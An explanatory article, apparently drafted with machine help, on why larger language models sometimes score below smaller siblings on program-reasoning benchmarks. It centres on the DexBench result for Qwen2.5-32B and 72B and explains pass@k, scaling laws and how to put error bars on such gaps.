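# When larger language models stop improving on code-reasoning benchmarks

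## Program-reasoning tests, model families and the expected effect of size

Program reasoning, or code reasoning, means working out what a program does without running it, such as what it outputs or which lines it executes. Programmers do this whenever they read code to find a bug. Researchers test it in large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants and coding tools, because a model that writes code well may still be poor at working out what code does.

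Models with more parameters, the values inside the network that training adjusts, usually do better on program-reasoning tests. However, *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test, DexBench, on which a model with 32 billion parameters beat one with 72 billion from the same release.

### Four tasks on one function

The Python function below adds up a list of numbers and starts again from zero whenever it meets a negative one.

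```python
1  def f(nums):
2      total = 0
3      for n in nums:
4          if n < 0:
5              total = 0
6              continue
7          total = total + n
8      return total
```

On the input `[3, 4]`, the loop runs twice without finding a negative number, and the function returns 7. Test builders commonly set four tasks on code like this.

- Output prediction: given the function and the input `[3, 4]`, state what it returns. The answer is 7.
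- Input prediction: given the function and the output 7, supply an input that produces it. `[3, 4]` is right, but so are `[7]` and `[5, -1, 7]`.
- Listing the executed lines: given the input `[3, 4]`, say which lines of the body run. The answer is 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8, because the check on line 4 fails both times and lines 5 and 6 never run.
- Changing the input: given `[3, 4]`, alter it so that the branch on line 5 runs. `[3, -4]` does it.

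A program can grade all four tasks. For output and input prediction, the grading script puts the model's answer into an assertion such as `assert f([5, -1, 7]) == 7` and runs it; Python raises an error if the two sides differ. For executed lines, a coverage tool records which lines ran. In DexBench the model's list has to match that record exactly, so an answer that omits line 8 gets no credit. For the changed input, the script runs the function on the new input and checks whether it reached the target branch. Hasanov and colleagues pair the last two as a forward task (which lines run?) and a backward task (what input would reach this unexecuted branch?). An item counts towards their joint score only if the model succeeds at both.

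Guessing helps more with some of these tasks than with others. Only one list of executed lines is correct, but any input list containing a negative number reaches line 5, and a model could guess such an input from the condition `n < 0` alone, without following the loop. Hasanov and colleagues suspect something like this when a model passes the backward task but fails the forward one.

### CRUXEval

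*CRUXEval*, by Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), is the standard test of output and input prediction. They gave Code Llama 34B, a Meta code model with 34 billion parameters, the name of one of 69 Python methods for strings, lists and dictionaries, and each time asked it to write a function that used the method, plus five inputs. This produced 102,000 functions and about 489,000 input-output pairs. They aimed to keep code that a good programmer could trace in a minute or so without notes, so they filtered out anything with imports, randomness, decimal arithmetic or a running time above two seconds. They then drew 800 functions at random from the remainder, each 3 to 13 lines long.

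CRUXEval has 800 problems because it was meant to be the smallest test that would rank Code Llama 34B above Code Llama 13B with high confidence. The larger model had already beaten the smaller one, as expected, on a pool of about 1,700 candidate problems, so this choice isn't circular. But 800 problems suit gaps as wide as the one between those models (7.5 points on input prediction and 2.7 on output prediction) and may be too few to detect narrower ones. The choice of problems alone gives each model's score a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

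CRUXEval measures something that code-writing tests miss. WizardCoder 34B is Code Llama 34B with extra training, which raised its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, from 53.7% to 73.2%. On CRUXEval, its output prediction score barely changed, from 41.1% to 41.2%, and its input prediction score fell from 46.5% to 42.8%. Newer models score far higher than either model.

### What pass@k measures

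A language model doesn't give one fixed answer. It draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the likeliest token. Scores on code tests therefore usually take the form pass@k, the share of items that at least one of k sampled answers solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most researchers now use. Draw n answers per item, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The item's score is then

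$$1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{n-c-i}{n-i}$$

and pass@k is the average of these scores over all items. The product is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include no correct one. Suppose a model gives ten answers to an item and three are right. Its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@5 is 1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6), or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut of 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives 0.83, and Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased. The estimator itself rests on two assumptions, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out: the n answers are independent draws, and n is reasonably large relative to k.

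Two models can rank differently on pass@1 and pass@5 because extra tries may help a model that varies its answers but cannot help one that repeats the same wrong answer. Temperature matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100 for one 679-million-parameter model. Gu and colleagues likewise report pass@1 at 0.2 and pass@5 at 0.8.

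### Families, siblings and variants

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under one name, usually with similar but not identical training. DexBench's 32B and 72B models belong to Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists seven sizes with downloadable weights: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B. A size ladder is one family's scores on one test, in order of model size. A reversal occurs when a larger model scores below a smaller one on the same ladder.

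All seven of those models are dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. It therefore has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number used for each token. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba's next generation, has 30.5B parameters in total but uses only 3.3B per token, because it routes each token to 8 of 128 experts.

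Each size can also come in several variants. A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests. For Qwen2.5, post-training used more than a million example answers, followed by two stages of reinforcement learning, which favours answers that earn a high score. A reasoning model has been post-trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. QwQ-32B is a dense reasoning model, and the original Qwen3 models have a switch that turns this "thinking" on or off. A comparison across sizes that mixes variants also compares training methods.

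Even when the variant is held fixed, models in the same family may differ in more than size. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained the two Qwen3 flagships, the 32B and a 235B mixture-of-experts model, in a post-training stage that merged the thinking and non-thinking modes. The models from 0.6B to 14B and the 30B mixture-of-experts model acquired both modes by learning from the flagships. Moving from the 14B to the 32B model therefore changes the training method as well as the size, so a change in the score trend at that step would be hard to attribute to size.

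### Why larger models should score higher

The expectation comes from measurements of pretraining loss. Loss is the penalty a model incurs for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next, averaged over a text, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss L falls as a power law in each of three quantities:

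$$L \propto N^{-0.076}, \qquad L \propto D^{-0.095}, \qquad L \propto C^{-0.050}$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, and C the training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Each law holds only when neither of the other two quantities is the bottleneck. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times as many parameters, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Taken at face value, the first law puts the loss of a 72B model about 6% below that of a 32B model. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, matters very little. This suggests that Qwen2.5 models can still be compared by size, even though the 7B model has fewer layers (28) than the 3B (36).

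Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the results of more than 400 training runs with a formula that treats parameters and data separately:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that no model can get below. The middle term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last term is the loss added by too little training. With positive constants, adding parameters always lowers the predicted loss, so under this formula a larger model cannot have a higher loss than a smaller sibling trained on the same data. Other researchers have since proposed functions whose curves can bend. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens.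 The formula is still the basis for planning pretraining, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which adds that predicting task scores from loss has proved harder.

Scores on code benchmarks have mostly risen with model size. Chen and colleagues found that Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, solved 13.2% of HumanEval at 300 million parameters and 28.8% at 12 billion, with pass rates rising smoothly as models grew. On CRUXEval, the 7B, 13B and 34B Code Llama models score 36.6%, 39.0% and 46.5% for input prediction and 36.4%, 38.4% and 41.1% for output prediction. The trend is less clear for the version of Code Llama specialised for Python, which scores 36.3%, 40.5% and 41.5% for input prediction. The last gain is too small to rely on given the noise that Gu and colleagues measured.

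The link between loss and benchmark scores is looser across language tasks in general. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with falling loss on only 18 (39%). Larger models did not do worse on all of the other 28, which include tasks where scores rise noisily or jump late as well as tasks where they fall, bend or show no trend. Results also depend on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, bent in one study and rose cleanly in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A reversal on a program-reasoning test therefore goes against the usual pattern for code but does not contradict the power law, which describes loss.

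### Names for the shapes of curves

The table gives invented scores, in percent, for five siblings on five imaginary tests.

| Shape | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 22 | 31 | 40 | 49 | 57 |
| Plateau | 22 | 36 | 48 | 49 | 48 |
| Inverse | 57 | 49 | 41 | 32 | 25 |
| U-shaped | 45 | 34 | 28 | 39 | 55 |
| Inverted-U | 22 | 35 | 46 | 54 | 43 |

A plateau is a range of model sizes over which scores stay about level, as from 14B upwards in the second row. Scaling is non-monotonic when scores do not move in only one direction as models grow. The relevant case for program-reasoning tests is the inverted U, in which scores rise and then fall. Much of the interest in falling scores comes from *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest awarded prizes to 11 of 99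 submissions. Scores on one of the winning tasks, which requires the model to disregard an instruction planted in its input, were later found to follow an inverted U.

The name given to a trend depends on the largest model tested. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, reran the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM family, whose largest model has 540B parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. Six tasks became U-shaped, one rose throughout, and four stayed inverse. In the invented table, the U-shaped row would look inverse if it ended at 14B, and the inverted-U row would look like normal improvement if it ended at 32B. A reversal at the largest size is especially hard to name, because the family has no larger model to show whether the fall continues.

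### Parameters, compute and release date

A ladder can rank models by parameter count, training compute or release date, and their order may change with the measure. In everyday talk about AI, people often treat "bigger" and "newer" as the same thing.

Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens. DeepMind's Gopher has 280B parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²³ operations. Its Chinchilla has 70B parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²³. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. It did so with a quarter of the parameters but similar compute, which was better balanced between size and data. If Qwen2.5's 32B and 72B models both trained on the full 18 trillion tokens, the 72B model used 2.25 times the compute of the 32B, so parameter count and compute should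 rank them in the same order. McKenzie and colleagues prefer compute as the measure of scale because it tracks performance better, but warn that comparisons between families can still mislead because families differ in their ratio of size to data.

Mixture-of-experts models have both a total and an active parameter count, so their position on a size axis is ambiguous. Compute per token depends on the active count and memory on the total, while ability may not follow either exactly. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measured the error of small classifiers that try to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The error for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was 0.044, while the trend line for dense models of the same family predicts 0.028 at its total size and 0.089 at its active size. Such models are now common. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*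 (2026) compares five open models, of which the two dense ones have 27B and 31B parameters and the three larger ones are mixtures of experts, up to 397B in total with 17B active.

Release date is different again, because almost everything changes from one release to the next. The largest dense models in Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families both have 72B parameters, but the pretraining data grew from 7 trillion tokens to 18 trillion. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts the next generation's flagship, a 235B mixture-of-experts model, ahead of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct even with thinking switched off, though it uses only 22B parameters per token. A larger model can therefore score below a smaller one in the same family while the next family, released a few months later, scores higher at every size.

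## The DexBench result: a 32B model ahead of a 72B model

On DexBench, Qwen2.5-72B scores well below Qwen2.5-32B. With five tries at each task, the 72B model solved 129 of the 445 items and the 32B model solved 204. These totals are calculated from the percentages that Hasanov and colleagues report separately for three groups of programs. The models were nearly tied on the forward task, listing the executed lines, with 253 items right for the 32B model and 254 for the 72B model. The gap comes mostly from the backward task, changing the input so that an unexecuted branch runs, where the 32B model got 340 items right and the 72B model 236.

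The preprint appeared in April 2026, and Hasanov and colleagues published the paper that July in the proceedings of ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

### Building the items

DexBench takes its programs from three existing tests: 298 of CRUXEval's 800, 100 of HumanEval's 164 and 47 of PythonSaga's 185. PythonSaga is the hardest of the three. In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) asked five postgraduate students to rate HumanEval's problems, and the students judged 85% of them easy. PythonSaga's own problems cover 38 programming concepts, including trees, graphs and backtracking, and GPT-4 solved only 12% of them on its first try. In HumanEval and PythonSaga a model has to write a program, whereas in DexBench it is given the finished program and has to work out how it runs.

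Hasanov and colleagues kept a program only if it had at least one condition or loop and at least one test case that left some lines unexecuted, because the backward task needs an unexecuted line as its target. Where several test cases qualified, they picked one at random. The programs they kept are 10 to 78 lines long, with a mean cyclomatic complexity (one plus the number of decision points) of 3.6. The list-adding function in the previous section has one loop and one `if`, so it scores 3. The most complex program in DexBench scores 19.

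The answer key for the forward task comes from the coverage tool *SlipCover* (Pizzorno and Berger, 2023). For the backward task, Hasanov and colleagues used a fixed procedure to choose the target:

1. Run the program on the chosen input and note every line that did not execute.
2. List all the conditional branches and loops, with the lines in the body of each.
3. Keep those whose whole body went unexecuted, and pick the one with the longest body.
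4. If there are none, pick the first unexecuted line that lies outside every branch and loop, such as a final `return`.
5. If that fails too, drop the program.

In the list-adding function, the input `[3, 4]` leaves lines 5 and 6 unexecuted. These lines are the body of the `if` on line 4, so that `if` becomes the target. The loop does not qualify because part of its body ran. The prompt then gives the model the line number of the `if`, and the model must produce an input that executes its body. Line 4 has already run, so an input that only reaches line 4 is useless.

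A small counting error was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from Anthropic, fail one of the CRUXEval items. The item's function takes a text and a character. If the character occurs an even number of times, a `while` loop removes every copy; otherwise the function empties the text. The task is to change the input so that the loop body runs. In the original input, the character is "m" and the text is "abbkebaniuuwrzvr", which contains no "m". Zero is even, so the program reaches the loop but never enters it. Changing "m" to "a", which occurs twice, would work. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that it needed a character with an even count above zero, but it chose "b" because it counted four of them when there are three.

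Picking the branch with the longest body usually puts the target in the program's main logic, whereas short branches are often early exits that only a very specific input can trigger. Hasanov and colleagues compared this default rule with picking a random branch and picking the branch that adds least coverage, using two closed models and what appears to be a small subset of the programs. On the CRUXEval items, GPT-5 Mini reached the target on its first try 85.7% of the time under the default rule, 76.2% with the least-coverage branches and 71.4% with random ones. Grok-4 also did best under the default rule. On the PythonSaga items, however, both models did better with the least-coverage branches. Hasanov and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with either Qwen2.5 model, so the size of the backward gap between those two models might depend on the rule.

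All three sources are public, so models may have seen the programs during training. Hasanov and colleagues argue that prior exposure helps less on DexBench than on tests with fixed input-output pairs, because a model still has to work out a new input for a branch that the original input missed. That seems right for the backward task, though familiarity with a program could still make its branches easier to follow.

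### From answers to scores

Every model got the same two prompts, each with one worked example and an instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer. The forward answer must be a list of line numbers in JSON, a standard data format. The backward answer must contain only the new argument values, separated by commas.

The forward task requires an exact match on the whole numbered listing, which in the published examples begins with an import and ends with the test call, so a model has to classify those lines as well as the function. Hasanov and colleagues also tried a more lenient measure, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of lines in both the model's list and the true list by the number in either. If the true list is 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 and a model leaves out only line 8, it scores 4/5, or 0.8, instead of zero. On this measure the larger open models came close to Gemini 2.5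 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, which beat them easily under exact matching. A model with a low exact-match score on the forward task may therefore have given many answers that were nearly right.

The backward task's prompt asks the model to change the original input, but the scoring also accepts a completely new input if it reaches the target branch. When Hasanov and colleagues removed the original input and asked only for an input that reached the branch, GPT-5 Mini's first-try score on the HumanEval items rose from 77% to 93%. They take this as evidence that changing an input requires more causal reasoning than inventing one. But a model could ignore the original input without losing points, so the original input may also have been a distraction.

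For the joint score at k = 5, a model gets five tries at each task. Every first-try score on the 100 HumanEval items is a whole number, which suggests that Hasanov and colleagues sampled one answer per item for pass@1 instead of averaging over several. If so, the first-try scores have more sampling noise than they would if calculated from more answers with the estimator from Chen and colleagues.

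### Thirteen models in order of size

The nine open models range from 3B to 72B parameters. The developers of the four closed models have not disclosed parameter counts. The table gives joint pass@5 scores, in percent, for each source of programs.

| Model | Parameters | CRUXEval | HumanEval | PythonSaga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba Reasoning 3B | 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
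| Llama-3.1 Nemotron Nano | under 10B | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small | 24B | 43.6 | 20.0 | 2.1 |
| Magistral Small | 24B | 21.5 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 33.2 | 25.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32B | 57.0 | 31.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 27.5 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 39.3 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | undisclosed | 73.8 | 62.0 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | undisclosed | 91.6 | 76.0 | 44.7 |
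| Grok-4 Reasoning | undisclosed | 84.9 | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | undisclosed | 95.3 | 79.0 | 70.2 |

Among the open models, the joint score rises steeply from the smallest models to the mid-sized ones, but the two largest both score below Qwen2.5-32B. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that the gains from small to mid-sized models do not carry over to large ones, and they single out the Qwen pair as the clearest case. They also make the more cautious claim that adding parameters does not guarantee a better joint score, which one genuine counterexample is enough to establish.

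The next table splits the joint score by task for five of the open models, since the score alone does not show which task a model fails. Each cell gives pass@1 before the slash and pass@5 after it.

| Programs | Model | Joint | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 32.6 |
| CRUXEval | Mistral Small 24B | 13.4 / 43.6 | 29.2 / 69.8 | 43.6 / 63.4 |
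| CRUXEval | Qwen2.5-32B | 18.1 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 71.1 | 57.7 / 79.5 |
| CRUXEval | Llama-3.3-70B | 8.7 / 27.5 | 15.8 / 38.6 | 49.3 / 68.1 |
| CRUXEval | Qwen2.5-72B | 14.1 / 39.3 | 34.9 / 74.8 | 41.3 / 52.3 |
| HumanEval | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 21.0 / 43.0 |
| HumanEval | Mistral Small 24B | 4.0 / 20.0 | 10.0 / 35.0 | 50.0 / 61.0 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-32B | 8.0 / 31.0 | 11.0 / 37.0 | 64.0 / 77.0 |
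| HumanEval | Llama-3.3-70B | 3.0 / 9.0 | 5.0 / 16.0 | 50.0 / 64.0 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.0 / 12.0 | 10.0 / 31.0 | 41.0 / 50.0 |
| PythonSaga | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.3 / 27.7 |
| PythonSaga | Mistral Small 24B | 2.1 / 2.1 | 6.4 / 6.4 | 44.7 / 53.2 |
| PythonSaga | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 / 6.4 | 0.0 / 8.5 | 46.8 / 55.3 |
| PythonSaga | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 51.1 / 61.7 |
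| PythonSaga | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 38.3 / 63.8 |

Llama-3.2-3B never produces a correct list of executed lines, yet in five tries it reaches the target branch on 43% of the HumanEval items. The other two small models have similar results. The small models' joint scores are at or near zero because they fail the forward task, and the joint score rises steeply from the small to the mid-sized models largely because the mid-sized models begin to succeed at it.

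### Where the 72B model loses ground

On the CRUXEval items, the 72B model is slightly better than the 32B at the forward task and 27 points worse at the backward task. To see how each difference feeds into the joint score, suppose that success on one task tells you nothing about success on the other. The share of items with both right is then the product of the two scores:

$$0.711 \times 0.795 = 0.565 \qquad \text{(32B; actual joint score 0.570)}$$

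$$0.748 \times 0.523 = 0.391 \qquad \text{(72B; actual joint score 0.393)}$$

The products of the forward and backward scores nearly match the actual scores. If the 72B model had kept its own forward score but matched the 32B model's backward score, the same calculation would give 0.595, slightly ahead of the 32B model, so the backward task accounts for the 72B model's whole deficit on these items.

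With the same two separate scores, the 72B model's joint score could have been much further from their product, anywhere from 27.1% if its successes overlapped as little as possible to 52.3% if they overlapped fully. On the CRUXEval items, all 13 models' joint scores are within about one point of the product, though models with scores near zero or 100% had little room to differ from it. This fits poorly with the idea that the joint score measures a single grasp of how a program runs. If one ability drove both tasks, a model should tend to pass or fail both on the same program, and its joint score should exceed the product. For these short programs, the joint score mostly just combines the two separate scores into one number.

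On the HumanEval items, the 72B model again trails by 27 points on the backward task, but it also trails by 6 on the forward task. Multiplying each model's two success rates gives 28.5% for the 32B model and 15.5% for the 72B, against actual joint scores of 31% and 12%. The 32B model reached the target branch on 31 of the 37 programs whose executed lines it listed correctly; the 72B model did so on 12 of 31. About a third of the 19-point gap in joint scores comes from how each model's successes on the two tasks overlap, which could easily be chance in a sample this small.

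The pattern is reversed on the PythonSaga items. At pass@5, the 72B model leads on the backward task, reaching 30 targets to the 32B model's 26. But it lists the executed lines correctly for none of the 47 programs, while the 32B model does so for four. The 32B model also answers the backward task correctly for three of those four, which gives it a joint score of 6.4%. At pass@1, neither model solves any item jointly. Hasanov and colleagues are right that the 32B model wins on all three sources at pass@5, but its win on PythonSaga comes from only three programs.

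Extra tries widen the backward gap on the CRUXEval items. The 32B model goes from 172 correct items with one try to 237 with five, and the 72B model from 123 to 156. If the single try is one of the five, the 32B model later solved 65 of the 126 items it had first missed, and the 72B model only 33 of 175. The larger model seems to have repeated its failures more often. Its answers may vary too little from try to try, or it may make a consistent mistake, such as misreading what the prompt means by the target line or writing the arguments in the wrong format. On the PythonSaga items, however, the 72B model later solved 12 of the 29 it had first missed and the 32B model 4 of 25, so a mistake that affected every kind of program equally is unlikely.

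The 72B model also has its best backward score, 63.8%, on the most complex programs, compared with 52.3% on the CRUXEval items. This makes a general inability to reason from a branch back to an input unlikely, because that weakness should show most where the control flow is hardest. But other models' backward scores don't follow the order of difficulty either. QwQ-32B rises from 63.1% on the CRUXEval items to 80.9% on PythonSaga, and Claude Sonnet 4 stays about level (96.3% and 95.7%) while its forward score drops from 98.7% to 72.3%. Complexity mainly hurts the forward task, and something other than difficulty probably held back the 72B model on the shorter programs.

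### What the choice of models leaves open

No family in DexBench has three sizes. The rise in scores therefore comes from comparing Jamba, Nemotron and small Llama models with mid-sized models from Mistral and Alibaba, while the fall comes from one pair of Qwen models. The joint score on the CRUXEval items rises from 0% to 27.5% between the two Llama models, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size because they belong to different releases (3.2 and 3.3) and DexBench includes no Llama model between them. Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes, but DexBench includes only the two largest, so it is unclear whether scores in this family rise up to 32B and then fall, or whether the 32B model is unusually good for its family.

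Hasanov and colleagues also group the models inconsistently. They define mid-sized models as 20B to 30B and large ones as 30B to 70B, yet they count the two 32B models as mid-sized. This choice determines which class scores higher on the CRUXEval items. Under their grouping, the four mid-sized models average 38.8% jointly at pass@5 and the two large ones 33.4%. If the 32B models move to the large class, as the stated limits require, the mid-sized average falls to 32.6% and the large average rises to 39.3%. The HumanEval averages also switch order, but narrowly. A claim about size classes is therefore much weaker than the direct comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, which does not depend on how the models are grouped.

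The two largest open models also have different weaknesses. Llama-3.3-70B does tolerably on the backward task with the CRUXEval items (68.1%, ahead of Mistral Small) but poorly on the forward task (38.6%, against Mistral Small's 69.8%). Qwen2.5-72B does tolerably on the forward task but poorly on the backward task. Because the two models' joint scores are low for different reasons, they are poor evidence of a common effect of size.

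All four closed models beat every open model on each source at pass@5, and Claude Sonnet 4 reaches 95.3% on the CRUXEval items. Some of them may well be larger than 72B, which would be evidence against a simple rule that scores fall beyond some size. But their sizes are undisclosed, so they cannot be included in the comparison by size. Hasanov and colleagues treat them as a reference for what was achievable, though all four date from 2025 and are now old even for that purpose.

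The paper also omits basic facts about the Qwen runs. Hasanov and colleagues mark both Llama models as instruction-tuned but list the others only as Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists every size in both a base and an instruction-tuned version. A base model would be more likely to stray from a strict answer format. Alibaba also offers quantised copies of the tuned models, which store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the 72B model needs about 144 gigabytes for its weights and the 32B about 64, so there is more reason to quantise the larger one. Hasanov and colleagues do not say whether they did so, and they give no temperature or limit on answer length. The two Qwen models share a vocabulary and the same maximum context and output lengths, so a built-in length limit is unlikely to explain the result. Anyone repeating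 the comparison should first check the released code for the exact model versions and settings.

None of the follow-up experiments tested for a cause of the 72B model's drop. The tests of target selection and of removing the original input used GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4, and the manual inspection of wrong answers covered only the four closed models. A useful first step would be to read the 72B model's answers to the 142 CRUXEval items on which all five backward attempts failed, and separate malformed answers from valid inputs that miss the branch. If most are malformed, the reversal is weak evidence about program reasoning.

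## How to measure a reversal and tell it from noise

If two models from the same family were equally good at a task, the larger one would still score lower about half the time. On DexBench's joint score at pass@5, Qwen2.5-72B trails Qwen2.5-32B by 53 items on the CRUXEval programs, 19 on HumanEval and 3 on PythonSaga. Hasanov and colleagues give no error bars for these gaps, but readers can calculate some from the reported percentages.

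### A procedure

1. Choose the models before looking at any scores. Take one family, one variant (all base or all instruction-tuned) and at least three sizes.
2. Give every model the same items, prompt, temperature, answer-length limit and number of tries.
3. Record which items each model solves as well as its total.
4. For each pair of sizes, calculate the difference in score and a 95% interval around it.
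5. Count every comparison inspected, including those that showed nothing, and correct for that number.
6. Call the result a reversal if it still favours the smaller model after the correction. Call it a peak only if some middle size beats both a smaller and a larger sibling.

DexBench tested only two Qwen2.5 sizes, so it could establish a reversal but not a peak. When a middle size is picked out because it scored highest, its score is probably partly luck, so the peak needs a second test on new items.

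Another check is to run one model twice and compare the runs as if they came from different models. Any difference between the runs must be noise, so a method that often finds a "reversal" between them is too sensitive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind.

### Error bars on the DexBench gaps

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the test and its score on the whole pool. If models A and B solve shares p_A and p_B of n items, the standard error of the difference is

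$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap. The table applies this to the joint scores, in percent.

| Programs (items) | Tries | 32B | 72B | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval (298) | 5 | 57.0 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 to 25.6 | 0.00002 |
| CRUXEval (298) | 1 | 18.1 | 14.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.9 to 9.9 | 0.22 |
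| HumanEval (100) | 5 | 31.0 | 12.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 7.9 to 30.1 | 0.002 |
| HumanEval (100) | 1 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 to 12.7 | 0.035 |
| PythonSaga (47) | 5 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 | −0.6 to 13.4 | 0.24 |

The last column comes from Fisher's exact test, which holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the two models at least this unevenly, in either direction. On PythonSaga there are three successes, and chance would give all three to the same model about 24% of the time.

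Chance is a poor explanation for the pass@5 gaps on CRUXEval and HumanEval. The pass@1 gap on CRUXEval could easily be chance, but its interval also includes a deficit of almost 10 points, so this result is not evidence that the models perform equally well.

The formula fails for PythonSaga, where it gives the 72B model's score of 0 out of 47 a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against such normal-approximation intervals below a few hundred items. In its simulations with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often with fewer items. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed items, had the same problem.

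Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian calculation. The Wilson intervals on PythonSaga are 0% to 7.6% for the 72B model and 2.2% to 17.2% for the 32B model, and they overlap considerably. The Bayesian calculation, which initially treats every success rate as equally likely, gives a 94% probability that the 32B model is better. This seems like stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.24, partly because Fisher's test is conservative with small samples. Even so, three items are too few to support the claim that the reversal extends to the most complex programs.

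Error bars also come out too narrow when an analyst treats related observations as independent. Five answers to each of 298 items provide less information than 1,490 independent observations, because answers to the same item tend to succeed or fail together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore resamples whole items with all their answers. Related items cause the same problem. Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. CRUXEval's functions might form groups too, since Code Llama generated them around only 69 Python methods, but nobody seems to have checked whether this matters for DexBench.

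Other choices, such as the wording of the prompt, add noise that these formulas don't capture. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for an error of that size would raise the standard error on the CRUXEval pass@5 gap from 4.0 points to between 6.7 and 10, and at the upper end the gap would no longer be significant. This is probably too pessimistic for DexBench, which grades answers by running code, without the noise of an AI judge. Even so, a second run with a reworded prompt would be more reassuring than a smaller p-value.

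### Why a paired test is better

Both Qwen models attempted the same items, yet the calculations above treat them as if they had sat different exams. Hard items tend to be hard for both models, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. Miller gives the paired standard error as

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

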